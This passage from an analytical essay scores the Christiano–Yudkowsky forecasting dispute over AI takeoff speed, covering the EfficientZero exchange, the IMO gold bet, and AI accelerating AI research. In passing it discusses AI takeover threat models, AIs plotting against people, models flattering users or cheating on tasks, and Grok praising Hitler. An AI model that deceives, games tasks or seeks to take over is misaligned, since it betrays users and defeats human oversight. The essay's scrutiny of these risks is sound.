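Yudkowsky might answer that the jumps did come, and point to AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. These examples only help his case if such events were very unlikely on Christiano's view. Christiano accepted AlphaFold as evidence against him, but didn't think it was much evidence. Yudkowsky also estimates that he should win points once every year or two, which is much more often than 10% a year and should give him between two and five wins in five years.

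Cotra's basket would have helped with the rarity of jumps. If ten independent fields each had a 10% chance of a jump every year, the chance of seeing none in five years would be only 0.5%, and seeing none would provide about 6 bits of evidence against the first view. Real fields of AI research are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker, but a basket would still provide it faster than waiting for one spectacular event.

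Evidence might also stay hidden until it is too late. In the LessWrong thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, Oliver Habryka compared asking for predictions about AI risk to asking for predictions about FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, before it collapsed in 2022. He expected AI to look great until it exploded, but was still willing to look for bets. His opponent replied that a theory compatible with anything before the explosion will lose to one that gives sharper predictions for those years.

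Habryka thought both theories would make the same short-term predictions and so earn equal credit. He would count it against his own view if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years. His opponent denied that the predictions were the same, saying he used one model for both AI risk and his everyday research, and that it made many detailed predictions. Habryka is right that equal forecasts earn equal credit, but the two would have to write their forecasts down to find out whether they were equal.

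### Can Christiano's view lose?

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view was also hard to test. Christiano expects smooth progress where the stakes are high and many people are competing, and in September 2021 he said that none of the deep-learning labs was close to paying for itself. Yudkowsky called it a shame that Christiano's view couldn't be falsified yet, because Yudkowsky believed the world could end before the labs made money.

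Kosoy objected that "crowded field" has no fixed boundary. When a startup beats large companies, a defender of Christiano can say that nobody else was working on its problem. Powered aeroplanes were an uncrowded field when the Wright brothers arrived, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group achieved transformative AI with some "Technology X", the same defender could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. Kosoy asked why anyone should draw the boundary in one place rather than another, and where Christiano's confidence came from.

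Christiano answered by looking at the task rather than the method. He would be surprised if a technology few people were working on quickly overtook the best existing one at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He said this sometimes happens but accounts for a minority of progress. On this view, the Wright brothers' flight is a weak counterexample. Cotra had pointed out that Christiano's view predicts a lag and a lot of investment between a first flight and any big effect on travel.

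Kosoy replied that a new idea might begin as only a slight improvement and then progress much faster, making old trends a poor guide. Christiano thought new methods usually start out worse than the old ones, but in big fields they attract serious investment well before they overtake, so people can see them catching up. Kosoy still doubted that this would give much warning. She would not be very surprised if a new AI technology emerged within a decade, and she thought software takes less work than other inventions to go from idea to use.

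Christiano did say what would count against him. He named several possible warning signs:

- AI that could run a fully automated factory for building factories, while people barely used it or it had little economic effect
- AI that could fully replace human programmers, while total investment in improving it stayed small
- a DeepMind demonstration worth, say, ten times what the company had spent on research
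- a clever innovation that did more good than using four times as much computing power, which he expected to become very surprising within a few years

He also said the world would be very far from the one he expected if teams of 10 or 20 people were getting hundredfold speedups as transformative AI approached. He conceded that the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, was already evidence against him. By his reading of the original paper, it needed about a hundredth of the computing power that earlier methods used to translate English into German.

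So Christiano's view can be proven wrong, but Kosoy had found a real weakness. Christiano himself predicted how an argument about it would go. Yudkowsky would point to a new application nobody had been measuring, and Christiano would say it wasn't very valuable. Or Christiano would extend a trend backward to show that there had been no jump, and Yudkowsky would complain that Christiano had made up the trend in retrospect. To prevent this, they would have to choose the tasks and measures beforehand.

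### The charge that the whole theory is unfalsifiable

In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu extended the complaint about missing predictions to Yudkowsky's whole case. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating human labour with AI, and would have a lot to lose if governments followed his advice. In an essay attacking the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, they called its method closer to theology than science.

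Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about today's training methods should make predictions about today's systems, and that it is unfalsifiable in practice if it only predicts what superintelligent AI will do. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or expect that systems as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, yet always find new evidence compatible with their theory. They compare suspecting a well-behaved AI to suspecting a co-worker who brings cookies to the office. The co-worker could be plotting to poison everyone, but this is implausible without specific evidence.

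The essay also says that the theory would most naturally predict that we catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and doing badly, so Barnett and colleagues can't also call the same claim untestable.

A LessWrong user called S.K. answered the essay point by point. S.K. wrote that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a takeover attempt would gain it nothing. This explains why we don't see such attempts, but it also means their absence can't show whether the theory is right.

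S.K. did better on the book's examples of strange behaviour, which Barnett and colleagues consider human rather than alien. In one, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler. S.K. pointed out that nobody had to trick it into this, since an employee had merely told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. S.K. also mentioned that some OpenAI and Anthropic models are fascinated with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive.

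MIRI's defenders had already answered an earlier version of the charge by arguing that a claim is testable only relative to a rival. They said MIRI made plenty of risky predictions relative to people who thought AGI was impossible in our lifetimes. But it may make none before the end relative to someone who expects equally powerful AI to turn out safe, and that person makes none relative to MIRI either. This fits how likelihood ratios work, since evidence favors one hypothesis over another only when the two assign it different probabilities.

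But the comparison can still favor one side. Suppose a rival gives a 90% chance to AI systems staying cooperative over some period, while a theory that permits anything gives it 50%. If they do stay cooperative, the rival scores about 0.85 bits better, even though nothing has refuted the theory. "Unfalsifiable" is then the wrong word, but the theory still scores worse for being vague.

Christiano's complaint is similar but leads to a different conclusion. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts much of the risk and questions only how Yudkowsky became so much more certain of it. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks. That standard would count against Christiano's 20% as well as Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

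## The predictions they stated and how they came out

Christiano and Yudkowsky put probabilities on one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They also made looser guesses about translation, cars and chatbots. In November 2021 they argued over one research result until Yudkowsky conceded a point. They never set up the basket of bets that Cotra proposed.

### EfficientZero

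On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, might falsify Christiano's view because it had learned from only 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, 2,000 times as many, but had apparently also reached a higher standard of play. Yudkowsky asked the EfficientZero paper's first author how many frames the previous best method would have needed to match EfficientZero. The author replied that the team hadn't measured this systematically because the runs cost too much.

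The writer Gwern Branwen estimated the gain at about fourfold. Christiano could believe that, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He pointed out that MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little play. A smaller academic group held it, with a program that predicted the game in more detail than MuZero did but didn't search ahead through possible moves. EfficientZero did both. Christiano guessed that an academic would have expected this combination to work, and that the main obstacle was the work of rebuilding MuZero. EfficientZero's success would have surprised him more if DeepMind had already made a comparable effort and failed, in which case he might have given a newcomer only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress.

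Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was puzzled that the argument had continued after the fourfold estimate, because he had thought Yudkowsky was claiming a gain of at least tenfold. Yudkowsky said he had at first expected a gain of between tenfold and a hundredfold, and agreed that fourfold over two years was standard for software and didn't challenge Christiano's view. But he didn't think the dangerous step had to look large. In the story he was drafting about how the world might end, Google publishes what looks like a 20% improvement, and another project uses it to make a system that keeps learning as it runs, which nobody could do before. If that's how it happens, efficiency benchmarks are a poor test of his view, because the step that matters would barely show up on them.

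Within days, DeepMind published a similar method. A DeepMind employee told the researcher Beth Barnes that people there had tried the key idea before they were focused on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and then ignored it for a while. On 26 November, Christiano listed three facts that supported his view: the gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had similar results of its own, and DeepMind had not cared much about the measure. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true, so he should get some credit when all three were. He was right, because if a surprising result would have been evidence for Yudkowsky, an unsurprising one must be at least slight evidence for Christiano.

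Yudkowsky replied, "I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point." He attributed some of his mistake to rushing in with exciting news, but not all of it. His model had allowed for such a jump, Christiano's had implied it shouldn't happen, and it mostly hadn't. He also made his point here that evidence for jumps is rare but large, and Christiano agreed that the update was small. Neither man had stated a probability beforehand, so we can't calculate how many bits of evidence the point was worth.

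### Gold at the Olympiad

The same month, they found an event they clearly disagreed about. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win IMO gold by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and the scores needed for medals.

Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to reach gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rules usually took to be problem 6. Yudkowsky gave no number for that. He had given gold a chance of "at least" 16%, so Christiano invited him to raise the number, and later treated it as exactly 16%.

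At those odds, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or one bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, if none did.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved all but problem 6 of the six IMO problems. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI work, recalled that in 2021 he had predicted AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, by July 2025. He had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

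The result meets the terms. Before the contest, Christiano had posted rules on the play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept proofs in ordinary language and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The system had to exist before the contest, submit one proof per problem, and finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours. The two men had based their forecasts on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest that also required the AI to be open source. Neither winning model was open source, but Yudkowsky had called that requirement foolish in 2021, and Christiano's rules left it out. According to a comment under the 2022 post, Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved to yes.

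So Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit, the only score in their dispute based on numbers both men stated in advance. The win is less impressive beside other people's forecasts, because it did not come from seeing something that others in the field had missed. Soon after the market opened in 2022, one trader bet its probability down from 58% to 40%. The market was thin, but anyone who had held to 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits and Christiano by 2.3. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Christiano was uneasy about this at the time and wished Yudkowsky had made the more contrarian forecast.

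Christiano's 4% for the hardest problem also came out well, but Yudkowsky gave no number to score it against. Even if Yudkowsky had said 16%, Christiano would have scored only 0.2 bits better.

### What the gold medal was evidence of

Christiano said in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because such an early success would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than smooth scaling does. But he called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. AI theorem proving had little money in it and hardly any trend to extend, so the result would be weak evidence about his rules for crowded, valuable fields. It is even weaker evidence about whether an AI could suddenly take over, or how hard alignment is.

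The research group Epoch AI also thought the medals were weak evidence of progress in mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On his scale, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved problem 6 rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems at 25 or below. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The new models therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability. Epoch AI still credited them with greater reliability, because they wrote five complete proofs without logical gaps and had only one submission for each.

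Christiano's 8% already included the chance of an easy contest, so Epoch AI's argument doesn't justify it. He had warned in 2022 that an AI with four contests to try would probably meet an easy one. The argument does count against reading the result as a sudden jump, though. AlphaProof had solved four problems in 2024, and the new models solved five a year later. The two best-known winners were large labs using language models, but Harmonic, a much smaller company, solved the same five with machine-checkable proofs. Yudkowsky won because progress was faster than Christiano expected, but little about it suggests the abrupt progress they mainly disagree about. Christiano's planned move from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff therefore looks too large in hindsight.

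Before the contest, Christiano had more or less admitted his error about speed. In his note on the market, he wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks he knew well (he had competed at the IMO), and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he most disagreed with. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky with the problems. He had thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems, and the 2025 models did fail on the one hard combinatorics problem they were given.

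### Translation, cars and chatbots

In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and converse with them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was real-time text translation about as good as a fairly strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as they could. He thought speech translation would probably work too, with more delay and expense, but that video-call software wouldn't include it as standard. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting aloud between English and Italian, so Christiano was roughly right about the technology. But "almost seamlessly" is too vague to score, and Yudkowsky had no rival forecast. Both men expected translation to make little money, Yudkowsky because of competition and Christiano because Google would mostly give it away.

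Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. Tesla sold a product called Full Self-Driving that year, but drivers still had to supervise it, so the event did not happen. He also said that if Tesla failed, there was a 10% chance that its rival Waymo would have reached about half of the big US cities. Waymo ended the year carrying the public in only a few. Christiano had thought both outcomes more likely than not, but they don't show that he predicted better than Yudkowsky, who asked the questions and gave no odds.

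A commenter also quoted Yudkowsky as guessing, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. That guess was wrong if driverless taxis count, but it is unresolved if he meant cars that can drive anywhere, as the commenter assumed. Yudkowsky answered that even once people could buy a self-driving car, he could infer very little from his model about how much time was left.

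Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a real disagreement over romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these products passed $1 billion a year in revenue before self-driving cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves everywhere, and he wouldn't have been surprised to hear that they already had in China. The question was still unresolved on 2025 figures. The analytics firm Appfigures expected companion apps to take in about $120 million that year, and self-driving taxis were also far below $10 billion. Many people use general chatbots for romance, and companies don't report that revenue separately, so the two men might not agree on whether romantic chatbots have reached $1 billion even after they do. Christiano's milestone for cars also differs from Yudkowsky's, so both could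 turn out to be right.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecast most relevant to their main disagreement is about research itself. In the November 2021 chat, Yudkowsky compared AI companies to an investor who cares only about running speed. That investor would have backed cheetahs over humans for most of human history, because humans needed a great deal of accumulated intelligence before they could build a car, and by then they had almost won. He suggested that general AI might likewise earn little until very late, while the money goes into other technology.

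Christiano thought the comparison left out the important step, when AI starts replacing the people who design better robots. He asked whether that would happen an hour or two years before an AI could take over the world. He expected general AI to be mediocre before it was great, and the mediocre version to be extremely valuable for speeding up research, especially AI research. His best guess was that this would begin years before any decisive change. Yudkowsky said that AI replacing human designers sounded to him "like the world is about to end or has already ended".

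The next day, Yudkowsky described a more gradual start. He said some missing piece gets added and things start to happen, perhaps slowly at first, with humans still pushing the process along. At some point, the process starts to build on itself quickly. This scenario is much harder to tell apart from Christiano's during the slow part.

AI has since begun to do a good deal of AI research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate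 relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Christiano had described that stage in 2021. In November, after seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely.

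This favours Christiano, but only slightly. AI led a substantial part of one company's research for months, progress roughly doubled in speed, and the world did not end. Yudkowsky's remark about replacing designers is hard to reconcile with such a period. But Claude worked under supervision and had not replaced Anthropic's researchers, and Yudkowsky's gentler description fits these months well. He never said how likely he thought a long middle stage was, so nobody can calculate a score. Christiano's forecast can't be fully judged yet either, because he expected this stage to last years, and METR measured the acceleration against a period that ended only in October 2025.

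AI companies have also earned large revenues early, as Christiano expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. By his later count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of $100 billion in July. That is only about 0.1% of world output, so it provides little evidence about the growth test in "Takeoff Speeds".

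The speed of this progress counts against another of Christiano's 2021 claims, that Yudkowsky's timelines were generally too short. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

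Yudkowsky gave no dates in the 2021 exchange, so he can't be scored on this, but events have moved closer to his view, and so has Christiano. In 2022, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and by September 2026 he was estimating the risk of catastrophe over the next one and three years.
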